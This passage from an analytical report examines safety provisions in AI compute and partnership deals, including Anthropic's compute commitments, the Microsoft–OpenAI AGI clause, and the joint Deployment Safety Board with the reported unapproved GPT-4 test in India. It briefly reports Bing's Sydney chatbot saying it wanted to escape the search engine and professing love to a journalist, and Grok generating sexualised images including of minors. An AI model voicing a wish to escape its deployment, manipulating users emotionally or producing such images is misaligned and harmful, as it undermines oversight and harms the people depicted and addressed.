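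Anthropic does not seem close to that point. It expected to pay $69.8 billion towards its commitments in the twelve months after September 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That averages about $17.5 billion a quarter, slightly more than its third-quarter revenue. But Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This would cover the compute payments for nearly two years even if the company earned nothing, though it would also have staff and other costs to pay.

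The example assumes equal instalments, which is simpler than the real contracts. Anthropic's scheduled payments for one set of its longer-term commitments rise from $5.2 billion in the last quarter of 2026 to $44.4 billion for the whole of 2028, so an average quarter in 2028 will cost more than twice as much. The payments need not be wasted during a halt, because the developer could use the chips for further safety tests, for research or to serve customers of its older models. If its contract measures the minimum over a full year, it could also use less capacity during the halt and more afterwards.

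Turning away customers has a similar cost. Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its usage policy accounted for 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. If Anthropic cut them all off, it would still owe its cloud providers the same minimum, although it would free scarce chips for other customers.

### Whether long commitments push developers towards release

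Kahn reported that Anthropic told investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects its growth to slow. Better models are one of the main ways to attract customers. Anthropic's statement is the strongest published evidence that compute contracts encourage earlier releases, though it shows only that there is financial pressure, not that the pressure brought any launch forward.

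Purchase commitments probably affect a developer's general pace more than any one launch. With $131 billion on hand, Anthropic could absorb a three-month delay. But if it launched every model several months after its rivals, it might never earn the revenue it expected when it signed the contracts.

Anthropic may soon face a choice of this kind. It wrote in its amended filing that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety framework. The threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds up progress, and reaching it could trigger extra safety rules, as Rijo explained. If those rules slowed Anthropic's releases this winter, it would still owe SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, because it cannot give notice until January 2027 under the first of the two main agreements or until March under the second.

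A good reply to this argument is that a developer with enough compute already reserved has less need to accept high prices or unwelcome conditions. A shortage led Anthropic to rent Colossus 1, and it was still paying for that shortage months later. In the third quarter it used $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its long contracts and helped turn an operating profit into a loss.

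Having several suppliers also makes it easier for a developer to refuse a provider's demands. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's compute, which had required OpenAI to offer Microsoft the business before taking it elsewhere. If a cloud provider now demanded that OpenAI weaken a safeguard in return for more chips, OpenAI could look for another supplier.

But a developer can be independent of each supplier without being free to delay. Each new long-term contract usually brings another minimum payment, which raises the revenue the developer needs. Anthropic can resist pressure from Google more easily because it also buys from Amazon and Microsoft, but it owes the three of them at least $276.2 billion in total.

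The supply is also less secure than it looks from the totals. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments after September 2027, but SpaceX can give notice from January. If SpaceX left early, Anthropic might again have to rent expensive capacity at short notice.

Competition would push developers towards release even without these contracts. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to improve its own AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the hurry is due to compute bills. Waiting would cost less for a developer with no minimum payments, but its competitors would still launch.

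### Whether a cloud provider could withhold compute on safety grounds

Cloud providers' standard terms generally let them suspend a customer whose use of the service threatens security, breaks the law or violates the provider's rules. These clauses are better suited to stopping spam or attacks on other computers than to stopping a developer from training a model that might be dangerous later, because the training itself may not break any rule. Large customers also negotiate their own contracts, which can narrow or replace the standard terms.

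The published descriptions of Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft include no safety condition. They cover Anthropic's rights to leave in more detail than the providers' rights to suspend service. Anthropic warned investors that its compute might be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" by suppliers, as quoted by KSL, but this general warning does not state the grounds on which a supplier could act.

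From early 2027, SpaceX can give 90 days' notice to end the contract without a safety reason, whether or not the contract contains Musk's condition about harm to humanity. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that either party could leave "without adverse contractual consequences", according to Cape Fear Advisors. It also said that it could easily find other customers for the chips or use them for its own models.

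However, the notice period makes this exit poorly suited to an emergency, because a dangerous model could do a great deal of damage before the capacity is withdrawn. If SpaceX gave notice as early as the contracts allow, Anthropic would keep the first part of the capacity until about the start of April 2027 and the rest until the end of May.

SpaceX could also use the same right for a reason unrelated to safety, to demand more money. According to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese report, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that SpaceX could cancel when compute was scarce and offer Anthropic a new contract at two or three times the price. Musk replied that the arrangement could also hurt SpaceX, which would earn less if compute became cheap. Days later, in remarks that also did not concern safety, Musk responded to reports that Anthropic might stop renting in mid-2027.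 He said that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but that the opposite was more likely, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

SpaceX also has a conflict of interest in judging other companies' models, because it competes with Anthropic through its own chatbot, Grok. Euronews (2026) reported that Grok generated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days early that year, along with images of minors, and that regulators on three continents opened investigations. If SpaceX withdrew compute and cited safety, Anthropic would have reason to suspect another motive.

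A cloud provider has more freedom to refuse a developer before it signs a contract. In a post quoted in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026), Musk wrote that SpaceX would supply AI companies "taking the right steps" to ensure their AI is good for humanity. Any provider can apply a test like this when it chooses customers or decides whether to renew a contract, without having to prove anything to a court. But a provider that refuses a developer loses the business, and the developer may find another supplier.

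A large cloud provider would take a bigger risk by cutting off service after signing. If Amazon cut off Anthropic's compute over a safety concern and the contract did not allow it, Anthropic could treat this as a serious breach. Unless Amazon restored the service, Anthropic could then end the agreement, and Amazon would lose whatever remained of the $110 billion. Anthropic could meanwhile move at least some of its work to Google, Microsoft or SpaceX, so Amazon might lose that money and still fail to stop the model.

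## The AGI clause: a contract term tied to a capability threshold

Under terms that Microsoft and OpenAI first agreed in 2019, Microsoft would lose some or all of its licence rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). The companies reportedly rewrote this AGI clause in 2023, rewrote it again in October 2025 and dropped it in April 2026.

### What the companies agreed in 2019

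When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI was a nonprofit that had recently set up a for-profit arm to raise money. It needed capital for computing, but believed that building a product to pay for it would mean changing its focus. OpenAI announced that it would instead "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The word "pre-AGI" meant that Microsoft could sell what OpenAI built on the way to AGI, but AGI itself would stay with OpenAI, and the nonprofit's board could keep it off the market without breaking a promise to an investor.

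The contract stayed secret until 2026, when it became an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which he co-founded, of breaching a charitable trust. The 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The companies took this wording almost unchanged from the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI published in April 2018. OpenAI had written the definition to explain its mission to the public, but the contract used it to determine who owned what.

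OpenAI's nonprofit board was responsible for deciding when the company's systems had reached AGI, according to *OpenAI reaches new agreement with Microsoft to change its corporate structure*, a September 2025 news report. The technology writer M.G. Siegler wrote that the board would have made the declaration in consultation with Microsoft.

Accounts differ on what Microsoft would then have lost. The September 2025 report says it would have lost the right to commercialise the AGI system. Willison says it would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology in general, which would include the older models inside Microsoft's office software. OpenAI's phrase "pre-AGI technologies" fits the narrower version better, since a model does not stop being pre-AGI when its successor arrives. Under the broader version, Microsoft would have had far more reason to fight a declaration of AGI, because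 it would have had far more to lose.

*Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk's OpenAI* (Bass, 2019) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman calling it "crucial that AGI is deployed safely and securely" and Microsoft's Satya Nadella promising to keep AI safety "front and center". The companies also said that both of their AI ethics policies would govern the work. But a company can usually rewrite its own ethics policy, so neither could have enforced much against the other unless the contract fixed the policies' content. The news item on the exhibit mentions no such term, though it is very short and quotes only the definition.

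According to The Information, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred both sides from going into detail at trial about the risks of AGI, saying it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". The lawyers therefore had little room to ask witnesses under oath whether anyone had expected the clause to work as a safety measure.

### A threshold in dollars

The definition reportedly changed in 2023, when Microsoft made its much larger investment. In December 2024 The Information described documents that OpenAI had given to investors, and Willison reproduces a summary. OpenAI had capped the returns of its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only once its systems could generate enough profit to pay those investors their maximum returns, about $100 billion in total.

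Although a sum of money is easier to recognise than superiority at most work, the two sides could not have settled the reported test by checking OpenAI's accounts. The test was whether OpenAI's systems were *able* to generate the profits, so the two sides would have had to forecast sales, prices and running costs, possibly for many years. The result could also depend on competition, since a system that had the market to itself might pass while an equally capable one with three close competitors failed because prices had fallen.

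The reported profit test also made the clause much less of a threat to Microsoft. GeekWire reported from the trial that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent its board a memo in January 2023 projecting a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion in OpenAI. If that return was part of the $100 billion, Microsoft would have kept its rights until OpenAI's systems could earn it nearly all it hoped for.

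It is unclear whether the 2023 agreement replaced the 2019 definition with the profit test or required a system to meet both. The September 2025 news report still described the board as deciding whether OpenAI's systems outperformed people at most economically valuable work, as in the 2019 definition.

### The expert panel

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Fortune (2025) reported that the talks took nearly a year and were the main obstacle to the restructuring. OpenAI would have lost up to $10 billion if it had not finished by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. Microsoft was therefore renegotiating the AGI clause while OpenAI badly needed its consent.

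The October 2025 agreement made AGI harder to declare and the declaration less important. An independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. Verification would end Microsoft's exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to research methods, but no longer its rights to models and products. Those rights would run through 2032, which Siegler described as two years longer than before. They would also cover models built after AGI, whereas the 2019 terms would have let OpenAI withhold AGI from Microsoft altogether.

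OpenAI did not name the panel's members in its announcement or explain who would choose them, what evidence they would see or how long they would have to decide. Siegler thought a panel was better than leaving the decision to OpenAI's board, which had a conflict of interest, but doubted that a panel could define AGI when the companies could not. In February 2026, during the dispute over Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said that "the contractual definition of AGI" and the process for applying it had not changed. They did not repeat the definition, so readers still could not tell whether it was the one from 2019, the profit test or something newer.

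If OpenAI declared AGI too early, the panel could refuse to verify it, and Microsoft would keep its rights. But the published process began with OpenAI's declaration, so if OpenAI built AGI and didn't declare it, Microsoft, regulators and the panel itself had no announced way to start a review. Failing to declare AGI would be the more serious mistake for safety, because the most powerful system would stay under commercial terms written for weaker ones.

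### Compute thresholds and "appropriate safety guardrails"

The October agreement contained two other terms about very capable models. One limited what Microsoft could build before AGI. Microsoft had gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI, but OpenAI announced that any models Microsoft built for this purpose using OpenAI's intellectual property would be "subject to compute thresholds".

A limit on compute is one of the few limits on AI development that an outsider could check, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. It also applies before there is a model to test for safety. But the companies did not publish the figures or the unit. They compared the thresholds with "the size of systems used to train leading models today", which suggests that they might count the chips in a cluster rather than the total number of calculations. On that measure, Microsoft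 could train a larger model within the limit by running the same chips for longer. The announcement also does not make clear whether crossing a threshold is forbidden or triggers a further duty, such as telling OpenAI about the project.

The thresholds were significantly larger than anything in use at the time, so they did not restrict Microsoft when it signed. They also applied only "prior to AGI being declared", which suggests that their purpose was to stop Microsoft from using OpenAI's methods to reach AGI first. A rule meant to prevent the reckless development of AGI would presumably become stricter, rather than lapse, once somebody had shown that AGI was possible.

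The other term governed Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI. Those rights came "with appropriate safety guardrails", but the wording leaves unclear even who is responsible for the guardrails. Microsoft might have to install them before selling such a model, or OpenAI might be entitled to add them before handing it over. In the second case, OpenAI could delay delivery for as long as it could argue that the guardrails were not ready.

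Neither company has published a definition of "appropriate", named anyone to judge it or stated what would happen if the guardrails were missing. Courts often have to interpret words like this, and can look at industry practice to do so. But nobody has sold a model under a finding that it was AGI, so a court would have no established practice to consult.

### How the clause ended

The amended agreement of April 2026 never mentions AGI. It says that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison read as the end of the clause. *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* (Field, 2026) reported that the companies had removed the clause, that there was no longer a panel, and that OpenAI might never have to announce that it had reached AGI. OpenAI had not used the clause by then. In February, Microsoft still had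 the exclusive rights that a verified declaration would have ended.

| Version | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | A system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Rights to AGI, or to OpenAI's technology in general (accounts differ) |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion for early investors | OpenAI's board, in consultation with Microsoft | As in 2019 |
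| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Exclusivity, revenue share and rights to research methods |
| April 2026 | No test announced | Nobody | Nothing |

It is unknown whether the guardrails condition survived. OpenAI announced only that Microsoft would "continue to have a license" to models and products through 2032, which could mean with or without the old conditions. If the condition survived, it may no longer have any effect. It applied to models built after AGI, and with no panel or declaration, the companies have announced no way to decide when that period has begun, so Microsoft could claim indefinitely that every model it sells is pre-AGI.

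The compute thresholds raise the same difficulty because they applied until OpenAI declared AGI. If they remain in force and OpenAI never declares AGI, they could restrict Microsoft for as long as it uses OpenAI's technology. The April announcement does not mention the thresholds or Microsoft's rights to research methods. Without a panel, those rights would presumably last until the fixed date of 2030. OpenAI's confidential prospectus may contain the answers.

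### Why the clause was a weak safety device

The 2019 definition would have been very hard to apply, because each side could have found a respectable argument for the answer it wanted. A system might outperform people at work that accounts for 60 per cent of all wages but only 40 per cent of working hours, because it excels at well-paid office jobs but cannot do nursing or plumbing. It would be AGI if "most" referred to wages but not if it referred to hours. The parties could also disagree about whether the system has to outperform the average worker or the best one, and whether work that is slightly worse but a hundred times cheaper counts as better.

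*OpenAI has an AGI problem* pointed out that OpenAI would benefit from declaring AGI as soon as possible, because it would regain control of its technology, while Microsoft would benefit from slowing the process. Under the October 2025 terms, a verified declaration would also have ended a revenue share worth roughly $2.6 billion a year at OpenAI's 2025 sales.

This conflict of interest harmed Microsoft more than it harmed safety. If OpenAI had declared AGI too early, Microsoft would have lost rights to a model less powerful than OpenAI claimed, which would have been unfair but not dangerous. The greater safety risk was that OpenAI would reach AGI and not declare it, and it had reasons to do that as well. A declaration would probably have started a legal fight with the company that supplied most of its compute. It would also have prompted governments and the public to ask what OpenAI was doing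 to control the system.

The clause determined which company had the rights to AGI, so even a correct and timely declaration would not have made anyone safer by itself. No published version required OpenAI to test the system for dangerous capabilities, protect its weights or keep it off the market. OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's rights to AGI and started selling it the same day. The nonprofit's mission might have restrained OpenAI, but that mission applied with or without the clause.

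The clause also measured economic value, which is an unreliable guide to danger. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon might be mediocre at most paid work, in which case Microsoft's licence would cover it in full. A system that outperformed people at most jobs might be fairly safe if its developer could control it reliably. The two probably tend to rise together, since a system that can do the work of a skilled programmer can also do some of the work of a skilled hacker. But a model could become dangerous well before it outperformed people at most work, and the clause had no effect until then. The profit test was an even worse measure of danger, because a system's earnings also depend on competition and chip prices.

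### The case for the clause, and what replaced it

Despite these faults, the clause is the only published term in any of the partnerships that would have withdrawn a partner's commercial rights because a model had become too capable. Under most licences, the partner's rights become more valuable as the models improve, which gives it more reason to want each release. Under the original clause, Microsoft could not count on selling the most powerful system, and a nonprofit board that did not have to maximise profit decided whether the clause applied.

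Unlike most safety promises, the clause also specified in advance which company would lose its rights, which body would decide, and what the consequence would be. OpenAI would not have needed to prove that Microsoft had broken a rule or that anyone had suffered harm. Microsoft took the risk seriously enough to spend part of a long negotiation obtaining rights that would survive AGI. It may have given up several restrictions in the same agreement in return, but OpenAI gained mostly commercial freedom.

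A better clause could have kept this mechanism and changed the trigger. Developers already test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A contract could set a threshold for each ability and suspend a partner's right to sell any model that crosses one, until an outside tester confirms that specified safeguards work. The partner would then have a financial reason to build the safeguards, whereas under the AGI clause its only financial interest was in disputing the declaration. But the developer would still run most of the tests, and because both companies would lose money if a model crossed a threshold, they might agree to set the thresholds high.

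The companies have not announced anything like this. The nearest substitute is a set of promises OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) keeps the nonprofit in control of the new corporation, gives both the same mission and requires the corporation to publish the Charter from which the 2019 definition came. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, considers the most important promise to be that the corporation's directors may consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety and security.

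This goes further than the clause did in one respect, because it applies to every safety decision, whether or not anyone declares AGI. But it governs only OpenAI's conduct and does not reduce Microsoft's rights. If OpenAI's directors concluded that a model was too powerful for any company to sell, they could stop OpenAI from selling it. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032, and under the terms announced in April, no level of capability would end it sooner.

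## Joint safety review before release: the Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Partners can also agree to review a new model together before either offers it to customers. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to do this. The board was better suited to preventing harm than the AGI clause because it was meant to review models well short of AGI, before their public release. But Microsoft appears to have bypassed it at least once, and no penalty is known.

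### How Microsoft described the board

In October 2023 the British government asked AI companies for their safety policies ahead of an international summit. In its reply, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it and OpenAI had established the board's processes in 2021, well before any law or outside commitment required them. The two companies had jointly defined "capability thresholds", levels of ability that trigger a review of models "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment means building a model into a product, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's GPT-4 in its search engine Bing.

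For each review, teams from both companies documented how the companies had looked for, measured and reduced risks. The evidence could include adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and evaluations by outsiders "as appropriate". The teams worked from Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook, and from OpenAI's experience of building models. Part of the review was to find out what the model could do. Microsoft wrote that the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

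Microsoft then ran its own review, which tested the model inside a finished product. A product can have safeguards that the bare model lacks. In Bing's chatbot, for instance, Microsoft limited the length of each conversation because long ones tended to drift. A product can also create risks that a test of the model alone would miss, such as users trusting an answer because it appears in a search engine.

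It made sense for both companies to take part in the first review. Microsoft's licence let it launch its own products, which a review of OpenAI's launches alone would have missed. OpenAI knew more about the model, and Microsoft knew more about where it would be used.

### What the description leaves out

Microsoft did not name the board's members or say how many each company appointed. It gave no voting rule or threshold figures, and did not say whether the board could block a release or only advise against it. The opening post of *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, an online forum discussion, called the details "opaque".

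Whether one company can block a release depends on the board's voting rule. Suppose each company appoints three members. If a release needs a majority in favour, either company's members can block it by voting together, but if it takes a majority against to stop a release, neither company can block one alone. Both rules fit Microsoft's description of the board, but only the first would have let OpenAI keep an unready model out of Bing.

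The thresholds matter as much, because a model below them needs no joint review. A company that improves a model in small steps might argue that no single step crosses a threshold, even if the final model is much more capable than the one the board approved.

| Question | What Microsoft disclosed | What it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | Both companies take part in reviews | Whether either promised not to release a model without approval |
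| To whom? | The board is joint | Whether the duty is in the contract |
| What triggers it? | Capability thresholds that the companies set together | The thresholds |
| Who checks? | Teams from both companies prepare the documents | Whether anyone outside the two companies sees them |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | Any penalty, or any right to halt a release |

On paper, this commitment is still better than most in these partnerships because it specifies what triggers a review and lets each company check the other. Its main weakness is that both companies earn money from a release. They are most likely to restrain each other when only one wants to go ahead, as seems to have been the case in 2022.

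### The India test

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing on users in India. By most accounts it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release until March 2023, and Microsoft did not have the joint board's approval.

The first public signs appeared in February 2023, soon after Microsoft launched its chatbot to a limited group of users. It told the journalist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently had access to the chatbot months earlier. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, wrote that Sydney had run "in several markets for a year with no one complaining". According to Semafor, Parakhin later conceded that the team had missed some complaints. So even if Microsoft saw these trials as a way to find problems before a wider launch,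 it missed some of the problems users reported.

The claim that Microsoft had bypassed a safety review reached a wide audience in June 2024 through a New York Times article. The claim came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. He said that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, and that he had been told Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. The board then learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users but, according to Kokotajlo, did nothing to stop Microsoft from launching it more widely.

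Some of this was second-hand, and Microsoft denied it. Its spokesperson, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. The denial was plausible at the time because Microsoft had called a chatbot Sydney for several years, so a strange conversation with Sydney in India did not prove that the chatbot used GPT-4.

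Later accounts support Kokotajlo. According to the summary in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, drawing on insiders for a book about OpenAI, wrote that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the investigation found that OpenAI had advised against the test, that Microsoft went ahead without clearance, and that Microsoft later confirmed what had happened. If Microsoft did confirm it, the company withdrew its denial and the main facts are no longer in dispute.

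Shaw's mention of a predecessor makes it unclear whether the board existed in 2022, but Microsoft dated the board's processes to 2021 in its submission. Both statements can be true if an earlier body carried out the reviews and the companies later renamed or reorganised it. In that case the body's name matters little, because Microsoft had already agreed to a joint review before release.

Microsoft might have had a better defence in the wording of the rule. A small trial in one country is arguably not a "first release", and a company that sees a trial as testing may not expect to need permission for it. But the rule Microsoft described also covers downstream deployment, and a search engine that answers real people's questions is hard to classify as anything other than deployment. The people in India who used it did not know they were trying an unreleased model.

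They may also have had a less safe version than the one OpenAI eventually sold. A participant in the forum discussion noted that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and that OpenAI then spent about six months refining it with human feedback. The participant guessed that Microsoft had taken the early version and trained it further itself. This was only a guess about the 2023 chatbot, but any test in 2022 would have come even earlier in OpenAI's work on the model's behaviour.

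The harm seems to have been small. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified about the test in May 2026, during the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, and thought the model itself posed no great risk. Campbell worked on OpenAI's team preparing for AGI and left when the company dissolved it at the end of 2024, Piedmont Exedra reported. Even with a low-risk model, the episode is a fair check of the procedure, because following the rule would only have delayed Microsoft. If Microsoft would not wait for approval then, it is hard to be confident that either company would wait when a delay cost billions of dollars.

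### Who found out, and what happened next

OpenAI's nonprofit board of directors, which was separate from the safety board, was supposed to oversee the company. Altman, the chief executive, did not tell the directors about the test, according to Hagey. Tasha McCauley, then a director, heard about it by chance from an employee, too late for the directors to prevent the breach.

The directors also received wrong information about the reviews themselves. According to Hagey, Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. In May 2024, Toner said publicly that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions" (Fortune, 2024). A joint review cannot help a company's directors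 if they learn its results only from the chief executive.

No account describes any penalty for Microsoft. Bing's chatbot launched in February 2023 despite further warnings from OpenAI about the risks of building it on an unreleased version of GPT-4, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which cited The Wall Street Journal. That year Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI, increasing its stake. The Windows Central account of Hagey's reporting called the test a major breach of confidence, but OpenAI was poorly placed to punish it because Microsoft supplied its compute and most of its money, and OpenAI had no other cloud provider.

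OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, but he returned within days. The test was one of several things he had not told them about. He therefore came closer than Microsoft to being held accountable for the breach, though for failing to report it.

The public learned about the test mainly because Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, was willing to talk about it. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and those who refused to sign or broke the agreement risked losing their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. If he had signed, he could not have described the test to a newspaper without risking the shares. OpenAI later said that it had never taken back anyone's shares and that it would drop the clause.

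### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

The May 2026 trial produced sworn evidence about a later model. OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026).

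The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI launched in November 2023. McCauley testified that Altman had misled others about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*.

Witnesses and lawyers agreed less about what happened afterwards. While questioning an expert witness, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. Murati's testimony shows only that Altman gave a false reason for skipping a review, and accounts of it differ on whether one then took place. Molo was arguing a case and did not have to prove a premise before asking the expert about it.

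The expert was David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour. He said that if Molo's version was true, a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. That is an opinion about how a charity should be run, and Schizer had no firsthand knowledge of what OpenAI had done. But it explains why a safe outcome is a poor excuse for skipping a review, because nobody could have been sure of the outcome beforehand.

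It is also unclear which review was at issue. Some reports of the testimony call it "internal", which suggests OpenAI's own procedure, but Murati's description of a safety board that examined new models before release also fits the joint board. If the review was the joint board's, its Microsoft members should have noticed a major launch for which they had seen no documents. None of these accounts mentions an objection from Microsoft. The company may have believed that a modified version of GPT-4 fell below the thresholds, or it may have wanted the model as much as OpenAI did.

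The two episodes expose different weaknesses. In India, the review did not stop a test that one partner wanted and the other advised against. With GPT-4 Turbo, the dispute was over whether the model needed a review, and OpenAI's chief executive reportedly tried to settle it by citing legal advice that the lawyers had not given. A written threshold for review and a rule that only the board can grant exemptions would have made this much harder.

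### Whether the board still exists

Microsoft and OpenAI did not mention the board when they announced their new agreement in October 2025 or the amendment in April 2026. This does not show that they closed it, because the board may never have been part of the contract. If it was only a working arrangement, either company could have stopped attending without amending the contract.

Microsoft's policy paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) called for a system that combines testing by the developer, assessment by qualified third parties and government testing, which would be mandatory before release for the most advanced models. The paper's summary does not list joint review by a developer and its cloud partner, although Microsoft had presented such a review to the British government three years earlier. Microsoft may now consider joint review too weak to recommend, or it may no longer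 have such an arrangement.

OpenAI also has its own review procedure. In a letter to Altman, the US legislators Warren and Trahan cited OpenAI's May 2024 statement that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed reports on models' capabilities and made recommendations before deployment. This group could do much of the joint board's work, but it answers only to OpenAI, so even if it examined a model thoroughly, it might have no say over how Microsoft uses it.

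If the board still meets, the changes to the partnership have made it less useful. OpenAI can now sell its products on any cloud, and neither it nor Microsoft has announced that Amazon has a seat on the board. The customised models OpenAI is developing for Amazon might therefore reach customers without a joint review. Amazon would have good reason to object if OpenAI showed them to Microsoft, its largest rival in cloud computing. OpenAI might also be reluctant, since Microsoft now builds competing frontier models and would learn from the review documents what OpenAI was about to release.

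A board that included every cloud provider would have worse problems of this kind. Competitors would regularly see one another's plans, and competition authorities might ask whether they had discussed anything besides safety. An independent tester who reported to all of them would avoid this, but somebody would have to pay the tester and agree in advance to accept the results.

### How cloud providers treat models they did not build

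Anthropic has not announced a joint review body with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The FTC's study does little to show whether a private one exists. FTC staff reported no safety review in either of the Anthropic partnerships they studied, but they also reported none between Microsoft and OpenAI, even though Microsoft had publicly described the Deployment Safety Board more than a year before the study came out.

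Without a joint body, a cloud provider can rely on the developer's safety framework, apply its own, or decide case by case. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards those capabilities require. Amazon and Google wrote theirs mainly for models they develop themselves. In its framework, published in February 2025, Amazon promises not to deploy its own frontier models above certain risk thresholds without suitable safeguards. If Claude crossed one of those thresholds, that promise would not require Amazon to remove it from Bedrock.

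There is a reasonable case for this division of labour. Anthropic can examine Claude during training and knows its weaknesses, whereas Amazon sees a finished model, and running the same tests twice might waste time. But the arrangement leaves Amazon and Google dependent on a policy they did not write. Both companies test their own models for the same dangers, so they have the staff to check at least some of Anthropic's results.

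In 2023, Microsoft similarly distinguished between its own models and OpenAI's. It promised to have independent experts test new and highly capable models "that may be trained by Microsoft" before release, including for biological and cyber risks. It handled OpenAI's models through the joint board and its own product reviews. When Microsoft only offered a model to business customers and did not design the finished product, it relied largely on documents explaining the model's limits, which built on those OpenAI had published.

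Under its internal rules, Microsoft also looks closely at how people will use a system. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission describes "sensitive uses" as those that could affect someone's life opportunities, safety or human rights. A team planning one must notify Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and take further steps. This works well for software that sorts job applications, for example. It is less suited to a general-purpose model that anyone can ask for help with a cyberattack, because the danger lies in what the model can do and the customer may not reveal the use in advance.

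A cloud provider's strongest power over another company's model is to keep it out of the catalogue. According to TechStory, Microsoft did this for a time with xAI's Grok 4, restricting it to a private preview on Azure so that it could gather feedback, monitor the outputs and ask xAI for changes before deciding on wider access. Microsoft could do this without a joint board or an agreed threshold because it controls which models Azure offers.

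From what is known about the Deployment Safety Board, a cloud provider's refusal to host a model is easier to enforce than the board's decisions, because the provider can carry it out itself. But a refusal keeps the model off only that provider's cloud, and it works best against a developer the provider does not need. Microsoft would lose far more by refusing a new OpenAI model, and so would Amazon by refusing a new version of Claude.

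### What Anthropic's partners lost in February 2026

Anthropic's partners seemed to have less need for their own reviews because Anthropic had publicly committed, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The policy still has capability thresholds, including one on AI research that Anthropic told investors it might soon meet, but in February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors do.

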